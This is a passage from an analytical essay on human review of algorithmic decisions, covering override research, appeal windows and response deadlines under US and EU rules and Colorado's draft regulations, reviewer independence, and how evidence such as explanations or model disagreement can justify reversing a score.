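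Comparing the admissions officers with the British hiring managers is more informative than averaging all these studies. Both groups received scores and could disregard them. The admissions office never used the score as a threshold, and its officers read essays and recommendation letters that the models used differently or not at all. The hiring managers often didn't review low-scoring candidates' answers. The main difference seems to be whether anyone looked at a case after it received a bad score. The comparison is only suggestive, because the ICO gathered evidence from employers and did not run an experiment.

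### Green's objection to mandatory oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, who co-wrote one of those laboratory studies, surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argues that they share two flaws. People mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting a wrong prediction. By assuming that people can, the policies also legitimise tools that an agency should not have adopted. The agency can then blame the person overseeing the tool, the vendor can blame the agency, and the person is held responsible for errors she had little chance of catching.

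Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both for public approval before adopting the tool. He does not propose removing human oversight while keeping the tool.

California's privacy rules fit his worry almost exactly. Adding a qualified person takes a tool outside the rules, as well as making it look more respectable, and no one has to show that the person catches errors.

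Critics can reply that experts do better than the tool in some settings. Angelova and colleagues compared the overrides of 62 judges, which they could do because cases were assigned at random, and found that some of the judges did better than the algorithm. Cheng and colleagues studied workers at the child welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and the rates at which Black and white children were screened in for investigation. The gap between those rates was 9 per cent with the workers' decisions, and would have been 20 per cent with the algorithm alone. Taking away the discretion of these judges and workers would have made decisions worse.

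This reply refutes the claim that oversight never works, but Green's policy argument requires only that oversight often fails and that a legal mandate can't separate good overseers from bad ones. The 62 judges illustrate this, because other judges in the same sample did worse than the algorithm and had the same right to override it. His demand for evidence in advance therefore still stands. It is harder to meet for a new tool, because there is no override data until people have used it, and a pilot would have to come before approval.

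### What separates helpful overrides from harmful ones

Angelova and colleagues also examined how the judges who beat the algorithm differed from those who did not. The researchers collected facts from the case reports, including the defendant's residence, any aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. Adding these facts improved a model's predictions of the better judges' decisions and worsened its predictions of the other judges' decisions. The better judges were less willing to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. The sample of 62 judges is small, but it is plausible that extra information helps only users who can tell which parts of it matter.

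An override deserves more suspicion when it rests on information the tool already has. Kleinberg and colleagues compared bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions and found that judges gave too much weight to the current charge, which was already in the algorithm's data. Judges tended to release high-risk defendants whose latest charge was minor and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when it was serious. The landlord's employee makes a similar mistake if he refuses to renew the lease because the list of violations looks alarming, since he is counting the same information twice. He adds information if he renews it because he has seen the letter clearing the tenant.

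Feedback probably matters too. In an experiment by Dressel and Farid, lay people predicted reoffending about as well as a commercial tool, but they were told after each case whether they were right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that people did considerably worse in similar studies without that feedback. Working professionals seldom get feedback quickly, and because of selective labels they often get it for only one kind of decision.

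Whether an override is an error also depends on what the decision is for. Virginia's judges were lenient towards young defendants with high risk scores. That looks like a mistake when measured by reoffending, but a judge who thinks youth makes someone less blameworthy would consider it appropriate. The judges' departures from the tool's recommendations were also associated with longer sentences for Black defendants, which no legitimate aim of sentencing explains. A deployer that wants to know whether its users override well therefore has to state the aim first, then compare how they treat people who differ only in ways that should not affect the decision.

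An employer or a court with enough randomly assigned cases can run that comparison for each user, but a landlord with thirty leases can't. The landlord can still have the employee write down, before deciding on each renewal, one relevant fact that the tool did not have, or a note that he looked and found none. Because the employee has to do this whether or not he agrees with the tool, the rule doesn't make disagreeing any harder, and it would give him a reason to call the tenant.

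## Appeal windows and response deadlines

Suppose the employee misses the clearance anyway and the landlord refuses to renew the lease. The tenant then has to get the refusal reversed herself. The appeal window and the response deadline, which is how long the landlord has to answer her, both affect whether she can do that before she has to leave. Some laws set only one of these time limits.

Appeal windows vary widely, even between rules for similar cases. In the United States, Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled people. If a plan refuses to cover a treatment, the patient has 65 days to ask it to reconsider, according to *Reconsideration by the Medicare Advantage (Part C) Health Plan*, a page from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. People with health cover through an employer get at least 180 days under Department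 of Labor rules. The EU's Digital Services Act gives people at least six months to complain when an online platform removes a post or suspends an account. The EU's Platform Work Directive lets delivery riders, drivers and others who work through apps ask for a review of decisions that an automated system took or supported. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

| Rules | Time to appeal | Starts with | Time to answer | Urgent cases |
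|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 65 days | Date of the notice | 30 days before treatment, 60 days for payment | 72 hours |
| Employer health plans | At least 180 days | Receipt of the refusal | 30 days before treatment, 60 days after it | 72 hours |
| Digital Services Act | At least six months | Day the platform informs the user | No fixed limit | No separate track |
| Platform Work Directive | No limit | – | Two weeks | No separate track |
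| Colorado's draft rules | No limit | – | 10 days to acknowledge, 45 to answer | No separate track |

Colorado's figures are the same in the August and October drafts, so they are probably in the adopted rules too. The National Law Review's summary of those rules confirms only the 30-day deadline for deployers to send notice of an adverse outcome.

Neither draft sets a deadline for the tenant's request. In August the Colorado Department of Law wrote that people must be able to submit requests "at any time". The tenant could read this as a ban on deadlines, and a landlord could read it as only a ban on closing his web form at night. The tenant's reading seems better, because the department wrote "at any time of day" in another rule when it meant opening hours.

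### What starts and stops the clock

Medicare Advantage counts the appeal window from the date on the notice, so a letter that takes a week to arrive leaves the patient a week less to appeal. On 1 January 2025, CMS lengthened the window from 60 days to 65, which roughly offsets the mailing time. CMS's *Managed Care Appeals Flow Chart* still shows 60, but the mistake is harmless because anyone who relies on it will file early. In government-run Medicare, a patient who has lost a first appeal has 180 days to make a second, and eCFR's *Timeframe for filing a request for a reconsideration* counts them from the day she receives the result. Counting from receipt is fairer to her, but it can lead to arguments about when a letter arrived.

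Teddy Broe missed Michigan's 30-day window because the notices went to an online account he no longer used. Colorado's August draft would also count a notice as given once the deployer sends it to the last known address, but a deployer with two ways of reaching someone, such as email and post, would have to use both. A mailed letter would probably have let Broe appeal in time.

A person can also receive a notice on time and be unable to act on it. The tenant may need her data before she can see what went wrong, and the landlord has 45 days to send it. If Colorado had a 30-day window like Michigan's, the window would close 15 days before the data had to arrive. A 65-day window would leave her 20 days to find the letter that cleared her and write her request. A legislator who wants a short window could avoid this problem by starting the window when the deployer hands over the data.

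The deadline stops running when a tenant files her appeal, provided that the deployer, here her landlord, accepts that the request came from her. Under the August draft, he could require her to use an existing password-protected account but not to open a new one. If he couldn't confirm her identity, he could decline to act, but he would have to explain how she could fix the problem. If she has moved out and lost access to the tenants' website, she should use the other contact method that the draft requires him to offer.

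### What happens when time runs out

A Medicare Advantage plan can dismiss a late request, but it can withdraw the dismissal within six months if the patient had good cause, according to FindLaw's *Request for a standard reconsideration*, which reproduces the federal rule. The patient can also ask an independent reviewer to look at the dismissal. Michigan's rule was much harsher in practice, since the agency could start collecting once the 30 days were over.

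When a deployer doesn't respond to an appeal, the delay usually benefits whoever the original decision favored. Medicare addresses this by requiring a plan to forward the file to the independent reviewer if it upholds its own refusal or misses the deadline, even if the patient doesn't ask. Members of employer plans can generally go to court if the plan doesn't follow its own appeal procedure.

In Colorado, a refusal stands even if the landlord misses the deadline to respond. Only the attorney general can act on a missed deadline, and through 2030 must generally give a business notice and 60 days to fix the problem before seeking penalties, as Barnes & Thornburg explain. A landlord who ignores a request therefore has at least 105 days after receiving it before risking a penalty. Forwarding every case to an outside reviewer would be expensive for small landlords, but a cheaper rule would help,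 such as postponing the refusal until the landlord answers the appeal.

Deployers can sometimes extend their own deadlines. Medicare Advantage plans may take up to 14 more days under conditions listed in the Code of Federal Regulations. In California, a business has 45 days to answer a request for information about an automated decision and may be able to take another 45, according to the National Law Review.

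### Urgent cases

A Medicare patient can ask for a fast appeal if waiting the usual 30 days could seriously endanger her life, health or ability to recover. The plan decides whether she meets that test, unless a doctor makes the request, in which case the plan must grant it. The doctor knows the patient and, unlike the plan, doesn't save money by delaying.

The plan then has 72 hours to decide. If it upholds the refusal, it must send the file to the independent reviewer within 24 hours, and the reviewer has another 72 hours. The patient gets both decisions within a week, compared with about 60 days on the ordinary track. The 14-day extension also applies to fast appeals and could turn the plan's three days into 17. Appeals about prescription drugs move faster even on the ordinary track. CMS (2024) gives drug plans seven days to decide an ordinary appeal about benefits.

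Colorado's drafts have no fast track for urgent appeals, so a tenant with three weeks left on her lease waits as long as someone disputing last year's security deposit. The August draft would have required deployers to hold back the outcome during a review "where possible", which would help her more than a faster review if landlords complied.

Housing has no equivalent of the doctor, but may not need one. Both drafts require the notice to give the date the outcome takes effect, if there is one. A rule could shorten the deadline to ten days whenever that date falls before the ordinary deadline. Nobody would have to judge how urgent the case was, and a landlord who wanted more time could postpone the date.

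### Fixed deadlines and open standards

A legislature can write the right to contest a decision as a fixed procedure or as an open standard. The Fair Credit Billing Act, the US law on disputed credit card charges, relies almost entirely on fixed procedure. The cardholder has 60 days from the first bill containing the error to dispute it. The card company must acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and settle it within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. It can't collect the disputed amount in the meantime, and it forfeits up to $50 if it breaks the rules.

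Article 22 of the GDPR entitles people to contest certain automated decisions, but it sets no appeal window and doesn't specify how human review should work. The regulation's general deadline for answering requests, one month with a possible two-month extension, presumably applies to these challenges.

With a fixed 45-day limit, a tenant can tell without a lawyer whether an answer is late. If the law only required a "timely" answer, as the Digital Services Act does, she would need a regulator or a court to decide whether seven weeks was too long, and by then she would have moved. An open standard has an advantage where deployers differ, since a bank with an appeals department can answer faster than a landlord with thirty leases. A fixed maximum also tends to become the usual response time. The August draft guarded against this for data requests by requiring deployers to answer "without undue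 delay" and within 45 days, but for human review it set only the 45-day limit.

A law should specify when the appeal window opens and closes, when the answer is due, and what happens if it doesn't come. It should be more flexible about what the review involves, because a missing letter and a faulty model need different kinds of examination. Medicare has a fixed deadline with a flexible exception for good cause, which protects people whom the deadline would treat unfairly.

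Colorado's approach is partly backwards because it fixes the time for a review but makes the review depend on whether it is "commercially reasonable", so a tenant can't be sure she will get one. The drafts reduce this uncertainty by presuming that a review is reasonable when the outcome is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing. Crenshaw wants the review rule cut back towards what the act requires, and asks that the most demanding duties, including human review, take effect first if the state staggers the dates.

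Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, gives another reason to publish timelines. He argues that people accept an authority's decisions partly because they can get an impartial second look, and that good performance by an AI system can't replace this. His argument is about what makes people see power as rightful, so it applies even to a tool that is nearly always correct. It also means that a timeline deployers routinely miss could do more harm than having none.

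### Short and long windows

A short appeal window lets everyone rely on the result sooner. Once it closes, the landlord can let the flat to someone else, and the new tenant needn't fear losing it on appeal. The evidence is also fresher. A year later, the official who cleared the rejected tenant of the violations may have left, and the deployer may have replaced the version of the tool that advised against her.

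People who miss a short appeal window often have good cases. Someone who has to request a document from a court or a former employer needs more time than someone who merely disagrees with the decision. Others may discover an error only by accident months later, perhaps when a second landlord turns them down.

A long appeal window causes more trouble when other people rely on the outcome. A bank can easily reconsider a refused loan after a year because nobody else gets that loan, whereas a flat or a job goes to another person. For flats and jobs, a law could set a short window for getting the one refused and a much longer one for correcting the record and being considered for the next vacancy. A tenant who lost a flat over false violations on her file would still want them removed, since other landlords may see them.

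Colorado sets no closing date for requesting a review, but a tenant can still lose out by waiting. Under the August draft, whether a review is commercially reasonable depends partly on how reversible the outcome is, and a landlord can rebut the presumption in the tenant's favour by proving that a review could not change it. The landlord's case is much stronger once a new family has moved in, so the tenant's right to a review can become worthless without her knowing.

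### Why people do not appeal

*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) describes Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users about platforms removing their posts. Of the users, 230 had appealed and 245 had not. Some who hadn't appealed didn't know how to, and others didn't expect a reply.

The people who did appeal had much the same complaints. Platforms told them that they could appeal but not how, never answered, or offered no contact with a human. This suggests that people who did not appeal because they expected no answer were often right.

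About half of the survey respondents had appealed, compared with roughly one in fourteen of Michigan's cases. The gap is weak evidence about which system was easier to use, because people who fill in a survey about removed posts are probably more annoyed than the average user. Michigan's figure covers everyone in the records, including people who never opened the notice.

Neither figure isolates the effect of the window. A longer window gives people more time to find documents, but it may also encourage them to put the letter aside and forget it. An agency could measure the effect by randomly assigning people 30 or 90 days to appeal the same kind of decision. Medicare's change from 60 days to 65 is too small to reveal much.

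The response deadline can affect whether people appeal at all. Suppose a tenant values keeping her flat at $3,000, thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and would pay $200 to avoid the work and worry of appealing. If she is sure of an answer before she has to leave, the appeal is worth $1,800 to her. If the chance of an answer by then is one in ten, the appeal is worth only $180, which is less than the $200, and she may sensibly decide not to appeal.

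Lyons and colleagues look to Australian administrative law for remedies. Under that law, a notice of a decision comes with information about how to start a review, and the person affected can ask for a statement of reasons. This would help people who don't know how to appeal, but not those who expect no answer. The second group needs to see that deployers keep their deadlines.

AI has made appeals much easier to write. A tenant can give a chatbot her notice and the letter clearing her and have a usable request in minutes, and free websites draft appeals for Americans whose health insurers have refused to pay for treatment. These tools can also explain unfamiliar forms. But they can't supply a fact that the deployer has withheld, and a chatbot that invents one may damage a good case.

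Easier appeals also mean more of them. A lender that refuses 10,000 applications a month and needs an hour for each review would need four or five full-time reviewers if one refused applicant in fourteen appealed, and about 31 if half did. Colorado's drafts bar automated decision tools from carrying out the review, although Mondaq reports that the October version lets other software summarise and sort the material. Filing an appeal is therefore becoming easier faster than reviewing one. Lenders will probably use this to argue for exemptions, but a surge of justified appeals would be a reason to fix the tool.

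### The lease case, date by date

Suppose the landlord refuses on 1 February 2027 to renew the lease, which ends on 31 March. He takes all the time the drafts allow and doesn't postpone the refusal.

| Date | What happens | How the tenant could lose out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The landlord refuses to renew | He decides that the tool had no real influence, so he sends no notice |
| 3 March | He sends the notice, and she asks for her data the same day | The notice goes to an old address, or he can't confirm her identity |
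| 31 March | The lease ends and she moves out | He lets the flat to someone else |
| 17 April | Her data arrive. She sees that the clearance is missing and asks for a review | He argues that a review can no longer change the outcome |
| 27 April | He acknowledges her request | |
| 1 June | His answer is due | He doesn't reply, and only the attorney general can act |

She loses the flat 17 days before she finds out why. If a screening company holds the data, she may wait longer. The October draft gives the landlord 15 days, until 18 March, to tell her which company to ask, and she then has to send that company a new request. Crenshaw proposes 45 days for this step, so she might not learn where to send the request until 17 April.

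She can ask for a review before she gets the data, but if she asks on 3 March, the answer isn't due until 17 April, and she has to guess what the reviewer should look for. To be sure of an answer before the lease ended, she would have to ask by 13 February, which she could do only if the landlord sent the notice within 12 days of the refusal.

The 30 days allowed for the notice therefore harm her as much as the slow review does. The duty to give principal reasons, which the department dropped in October, would also have helped, because she could have enclosed the clearance letter on 3 March if the notice had mentioned violations. With that duty and a ten-day limit for urgent cases, she would have had an answer by 13 March, with 18 days left on the lease.

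## Who carries out the human review

Even an answer by 13 March would help the tenant only if whoever opened her letter could act on it and was willing to.

The Colorado Department of Law's August proposal required a reviewer to be independent of the first decision, know the subject, have the authority to change the result, and be protected from pressure. Mondaq reports that the October draft still required knowledge, authority and protection from pressure, but its report doesn't mention the ban on reviewing one's own decision. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the department has asked the attorney general for a formal opinion on the version it adopted in November, and the attorney general must issue that opinion before the version is published.

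### Independence from the first decision

The August proposal required that, "whenever feasible", the reviewer be someone who had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had. An employee who reverses his own refusal has to admit a mistake, and one who reverses his manager's refusal has to tell the manager that the manager made one. The proposal did not exclude reviewers with other ties to the employee who made the decision. The reviewer could be that employee's manager, who may have told him to trust the tool, or a colleague who expects him to review the colleague's refusals next month.

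SIFMA objected to using organisational separation as a test of meaningful review, arguing that the test should be the reviewer's competence and authority. The objection is reasonable for a lender where everyone who understands the credit model works in one team. It is also reasonable for a landlord with one employee, though the phrase "whenever feasible" probably already covers that case.

The importance of having a separate reviewer depends on what the dispute is about. If the tenant sends a letter proving that an inquiry cleared her, the employee who refused her can reverse himself without much embarrassment, because he had never seen the letter. If she argues that he gave too much weight to one late payment, he has already decided that question and is likely to give the same answer again, however competent he is. A rule could let the original decision-maker handle new documents and send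 disagreements about judgement to someone else.

The consumer side's best reply to SIFMA is that outsiders can see who reviewed a decision much more easily than how well he reviewed it. A deployer that wants to rely on competence alone should therefore have to show that its reviewers exercise that competence. Thornhill, in a comment published by Contestability, asks for records of what reviewers actually considered, which would serve that purpose. SIFMA also wanted to relax the rule on documenting reviews by letting existing business records satisfy it. Granting both of SIFMA's requests would leave the tenant with a reviewer from the same team and little evidence of what he did. EPIC's general worry that deployers could use parts of the October draft to evade responsibility applies to this combination.

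The October draft also lets small deployers use an outside reviewer. According to Mondaq, the deployer must stay accountable for the decision, the contract must shield individual reviews from the deployer's influence, and the deployer must supervise the reviewer's administration and performance but not particular outcomes. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) also reports that reviewers may be internal or external.

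An outside reviewer still has an incentive to please the customer who hires it. A landlord who never comments on individual cases can decline to renew the contract of a firm that often reverses his decisions, and cite performance as the reason. Medicare avoids part of this problem because the health plan doesn't choose the independent reviewer who handles a case after a refusal. Several landlords could get some of the same benefit by jointly paying for one reviewer that none of them could dismiss alone.

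### Knowledge of the subject and the tool

The August proposal required the reviewer's understanding to match the nature of the decision and the harm it could do. It also required training in accurate and objective decision-making, the information the tool considers, and enough of the subject to recognise when more evidence would be worth getting.

A reviewer needs to know both the subject and the tool because knowing only one can be insufficient. The department gave the example of a tenant who has paid on time, has no violations and has accurate data on file, but whom a tool still rates as unlikely to pay. An experienced housing manager might find the rating odd but not know what to do about it. The department's reviewer understands how the tool should behave, suspects a malfunction and has the tool audited. In the missing-clearance case, a software expert would be less useful than someone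 who knows how inquiries into violations work and whom to call about one.

Most landlords can learn about the tool only from its developer. The August proposal listed what the developer's instructions should include, such as how to work out the main factors behind an output. If the developer withholds some of this as a trade secret, the reviewer knows less, and the landlord can't make up for it with training.

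A shortage of qualified people can also become a reason to refuse a review. Colorado requires a review only where it is commercially reasonable, and the National Law Review reports that the adopted rules count the availability of qualified personnel among the relevant factors. A deployer that trains nobody therefore strengthens its own case for refusing, though it must support that case with specific evidence. Regulators should not accept a shortage that the deployer could have fixed with a week's training. The presumption in favour of review for basic needs helps tenants but probably not rejected job applicants, because the October draft's examples of such needs are food, shelter and required medical care.

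### Authority to change the result

Colorado requires that the reviewer be able to approve, modify or override the decision. A reviewer can have this authority on paper but not in practice. If a manager has to countersign every reversal but no confirmation, the reviewer can act alone only to confirm a decision. If the reviewer reverses a refusal to renew a lease but the software still blocks the renewal because the score hasn't changed, the reversal has no effect.

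The August proposal treated a full reversal as a sign that a review had been meaningful. That is true of the individual case, since reversing a decision shows that the reviewer had the power to do so, but reversals would be a poor measure of a whole office. A deployer could reverse a few obvious errors each month and confirm everything else unread, while a careful reviewer at a deployer that rarely errs would reverse almost nothing.

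### Protection from pressure

The August proposal barred upper management from steering the reviewer and required the deployer to protect reviewers from retaliation, but it gave no instructions for doing either. An order to confirm a particular refusal would plainly break the rule, but few managers would need to give one. A target of 40 reviews in an eight-hour day leaves 12 minutes for each, which pushes reviewers toward confirming decisions because that usually takes less time than reversing them. A monthly chart of reversals by reviewer, with the highest number in red, also discourages reversals.

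Medicare's WISeR pilot shows how money can add to this pressure. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model began in six states in January 2026 and is due to run through 2031. Technology companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should cover certain treatments that the government considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, pays each company a share of the spending it prevents, adjusted for the quality of its work. CMS has promised that a licensed clinician will make the final decision whenever a company finds that a treatment doesn't qualify.

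The promise meets the knowledge requirement if the clinician's specialty fits the case. It gives little assurance about pressure, because the clinician works for a company that earns more when Medicare pays for less. Outsiders can't yet check how the promise works in practice. They would need to know how long clinicians spend on each refusal, how often they disagree with the software, and whether those who frequently disagree keep getting work. The quality adjustment might offset the incentive to refuse, but only if it costs a company more than a wrong refusal earns.

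### California's human appeal exception

California's rules, unlike Colorado's, give people the right to opt out of the tool before it is used on them. Taft, Stettinius & Hollister's *Reminder* (2026) points out that a business then needs a workable way to decide without the tool. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the business can avoid this by offering an appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

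The exception saves businesses a great deal of work because anyone can opt out, including people the tool would have accepted, while only people it refuses have a reason to appeal, and most of them don't. If people appealed at Michigan's rate, 13 out of 14 people the tool refused would never have a person look at their case.

The accounts of the exception by Zweifel-Keegan and Taft mention the reviewer's authority but not their independence. This omission matters less in California than it would in Colorado, because when a tool is covered by California's rules, there is usually no colleague whose decision the reviewer would have to criticise. The reviewer could still face pressure from their employer, which also chose the tool.

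A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out or the appeal if it uses the tool only to assess whether someone can do the job or the course they applied for, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Software could therefore reject a job applicant in California without any human review. California's rules cover only businesses that have yearly revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado has no such threshold and covers nonprofits too, so the tenant's landlord with thirty leases would have duties there and almost certainly none in California.

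### Whether AI may help the reviewer

In August the Colorado department proposed banning automated decision-making technology from assisting in the review. According to Mondaq, the October draft barred such technology from performing the review but let other tools help if they only summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information. The change is smaller than it looks because the act's definition of the technology already excludes tools used solely for those functions, so the August ban, read literally, did not cover them.

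Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes the adopted rules as providing that AI "may not assist" in the review. This may be the August wording, with the October allowance for summaries either next to it or left to the act's definition. Either way, the rules bar a tool that advises the reviewer to uphold a refusal, but they probably allow one that puts a 60-page tenancy file into date order.

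The volume of appeals is the main argument for giving reviewers more help from software. A lender that needs 31 full-time reviewers could manage with far fewer if software found the relevant documents and drafted the replies. Software could translate evidence for reviewers who speak only English. A good model may also judge some cases better than a tired reviewer.

The argument against using a tool in the review is that it may repeat the error that caused the appeal. As with the scanner log in the warehouse, checking against the same data would only confirm the error, and automation bias makes the reviewer less likely to catch it.

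The effect is easy to miss in an average. Call a the share of cases in which the tool's advice is right, f the share of right advice that the reviewer follows, and d the share of wrong advice that he rejects. His accuracy with the tool is then

af + (1 − a)d.

Take 100 appeals in which 30 of the refusals were wrong. A reviewer working alone catches 20 of the 30 and mistakenly reverses 7 of the 70 sound refusals, so he gets 83 cases right. Now give him a tool that recommends upholding all 70 sound refusals and 25 of the 30 wrong ones. The tool alone is right in 75 cases, so a is 0.75. If he follows all of its right advice and rejects a fifth of its wrong advice, he gets 80 cases right. That is only three fewer, but he now reverses 10 of the wrong refusals instead of 20. Half the people he would have helped lose their appeals, while the deployer's accuracy figure barely moves. (The numbers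 are invented, but any tool that leans towards upholding refusals will have an effect of this kind.)

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and to make results worse when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and models have improved so much since then that the AI is now the better of the two at many more tasks.

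Appeals are unusual, though, because a tool has already contributed to a refusal and a person says it is wrong, often with a document that the tool never had. That document is the reviewer's advantage, and a summary may leave it out. If the deployer uses a summary, the reviewer should read whatever the tenant sent before reading the software's summary. Software could also list everything in the file that counts against the refusal. It is unclear whether Colorado's rules would allow this, because choosing evidence for one side goes beyond organising it. It would still be one of the safer uses, since a reviewer who followed such a tool too readily would tend to err in favour of the person appealing.

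### What affected people want from a reviewer

In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons and colleagues asked participants which review process they would want for an algorithmic decision that seriously affected them. The processes differed in who the reviewer was, how the review worked and how long it took. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. They also rated human review with participation as the fairest.

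People preferred a human partly because they valued dignity and wanted someone to understand their situation fully, but also because they thought a human was more likely to decide in their favour. That last reason is a prediction about outcomes, and it could be wrong. A reviewer with 12 minutes per case and a manager who dislikes reversals may be less likely to rule for them than a good machine.

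The loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues found no evidence that human oversight made a process seem fairer, which appears to conflict with the result from Lyons and colleagues. In the loan study, however, oversight was part of the lender's process, while Lyons and colleagues asked about someone re-examining a decision that had gone against the participant. People may care little who supervises a system until it refuses them. Both studies used hypothetical cases, so neither shows how people feel about a human review after it has gone against them.

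### Signs of a rubber stamp

A deployer can satisfy every standard on paper even if its reviewer confirms every decision without checking it. Review time is the easiest sign of this to measure. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to read a medical record, though Cigna disputed ProPublica's account.

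A short review time is weaker evidence of an inadequate review when the case is simple. The Colorado department gave the example of a shopper who is refused a store credit card because her credit score is below the limit. Once the reviewer has checked that the tool worked properly, he can confirm the refusal without looking further. It is fairer to compare reviewers who handle the same kind of case, and better still to check whether the reviewer opened the evidence. If the software shows that nobody opened the attachment with the tenant's clearance letter, the review failed, even if it took an hour.

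The August proposal required written answers to give reasons specific to the person's evidence and ruled out reciting the tool's general logic. Fifty replies with identical reasons would suggest that the reviewer had not read each file. It is also suspicious if a reviewer never asks for another document or finishes most reviews in the last half hour of the day.

Under the adopted rules, as Staney describes them, an employer can rebut the presumption that a score influenced a first decision by showing that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial information other than the output and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence that the employer has also decided against the output counts. The same evidence would help to show that a later review was real, which suggests that deployers should be able to produce it. In Staney's experience, few employers can do so yet.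 He can't remember anyone in his 20 years in recruiting asking a recruiter to show how they reached a decision, although employers did track how fast recruiters worked.

A deployer can test its reviewers by slipping a few cases with known errors into their workload, such as a file with the wrong tenant's violations, and counting how many they catch. A reviewer who confirms all of these cases adds a delay of up to 45 days without correcting the errors.

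## What evidence changes a recommendation

A careful reviewer can find a mistake in almost any file. An out-of-date phone number shouldn't affect whether a tenant keeps her flat, but a false list of violations might. So the reviewer has to work out how an error affected the result, which requires some idea of what the right result would have been.

### Three ways to be right

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish three decisions that people tend to run together. Take a lender that wants to lend only to people who will repay. Write y = 1 for an applicant who would repay and y = 0 for one who would not. The normatively correct decision simply matches that fact:

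d* = y.

Nobody knows y on the day of the decision, so the lender goes by features x, such as income and debts. Let p(x) be the true chance that someone with those features repays, and let τ be the chance the lender insists on. The epistemically correct decision is

d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

The lender doesn't know p either. It has a model's estimate, p̂, and a record of the applicant, x̃, which may contain mistakes. The actual decision is

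d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

(They assume that the score settles the case automatically. With an advisory tool, the last formula gives the recommendation, and the professional user can still depart from it.)

In the lease case, suppose the landlord wants tenants who will keep to the lease and sets τ at 0.75. Of every 100 tenants with three violations, 60 would keep to it. Refusing all 100 is epistemically correct, because 60% is below the threshold, but normatively wrong in 60 cases. Using a threshold means accepting such errors. The tenant can't prove in March that she would have behaved well until next March, but she can challenge a decision that differs from the one the facts support.

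"Correct" here means correct by the landlord's own aims. This framework doesn't address the separate complaint that 0.75 is too strict.

### What an explanation can prove

People who want to contest a score usually ask for an explanation, which researchers can produce in several ways. A counterfactual describes a small change to the person's data that would have changed the result. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) varies the data slightly, records how the score changes, and fits a simple formula showing whether each fact raised or lowered it. Anchors searches for a rule, such as "little money in the current account and a loan longer than 31 months", under which the model nearly always gives similar people the same answer.

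None of these exposes a mistake until it clashes with something the reader knows. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on German credit records and found that it refused an applicant who wanted 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't help. (They let this model overfit, and it was right in 68 per cent of test cases. Approving everybody would have been right in 70.)

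If a counterfactual shows that the model would approve someone very similar to a refused applicant, the model must be wrong about one of them, though perhaps not the applicant. In the paper's toy example, a single feature x between 0 and 1 equals the true chance of repaying. The threshold is 0.5, so the lender should approve people above 0.5. The model estimates the chance as 2x below 0.5 and 2 − 2x from there upwards, so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. Someone at 0.2 scores 0.4 and is refused. The counterfactual shows that at 0.26 she would have scored 0.52 and passed. Her refusal was right, and the approval at 0.26 is the error because that person's true chance of repaying is also below 0.5.

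LIME does no better. For someone at 0.6, it correctly reports that raising x lowers the model's score, but the true relationship is the reverse. The model overrates this person, at 0.8 instead of 0.6, but both scores clear the threshold, so the approval stands.

Their case against Anchors is weaker. They show that when a sound human rule conflicts with the model's rule, there is an error somewhere nearby, and they give an example in which the person's own decision is still correct. But the human rule in that example doesn't cover the person. If a sound rule says that people like her should get the loan and the model refuses her, the refusal is wrong. In practice, it is hard to show that a rule is sound, since rules like "people with high salaries repay" have many exceptions.

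### Equally good models disagree

Explanations mostly fail to justify reversing a decision, but Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other grounds that can. One is predictive multiplicity, which occurs when models that differ only in arbitrary training choices, such as the random starting point, are equally accurate overall but disagree about one person.

Say the lender trains ten such models, and six refuse an applicant while four approve her. If she deserves the loan, six models are wrong, and if she doesn't, four are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about her. In general the chance is at least

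min(share that approve, share that refuse).

This figure can never exceed one half, so it can't show by itself that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. It also doesn't reflect whether the lender's own model agrees with the majority. If nine models in ten would approve her, the bound is 10 per cent whether the lender uses one of the nine or the one that would refuse her. A reviewer should care about that difference, because a lender needs a good reason to prefer a model that disagrees with all the others.

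The estimate is also too low when there are few models. If 40 per cent of possible models would approve her, a lender that trains only two will report 24 per cent on average, because both will often agree. A lender could therefore look more certain by testing fewer models. Agreement also proves little if every model uses the same inaccurate file, as all ten would refuse the tenant with the false violations.

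A reviewer can use the spread of the scores to decide what to do next. Ten scores between 0.73 and 0.77, against a threshold of 0.75, suggest a borderline case that more modelling won't settle. Scores from 0.4 to 0.95 suggest that the models have little information about people like her, so it is worth asking her for more details.

### An input is wrong

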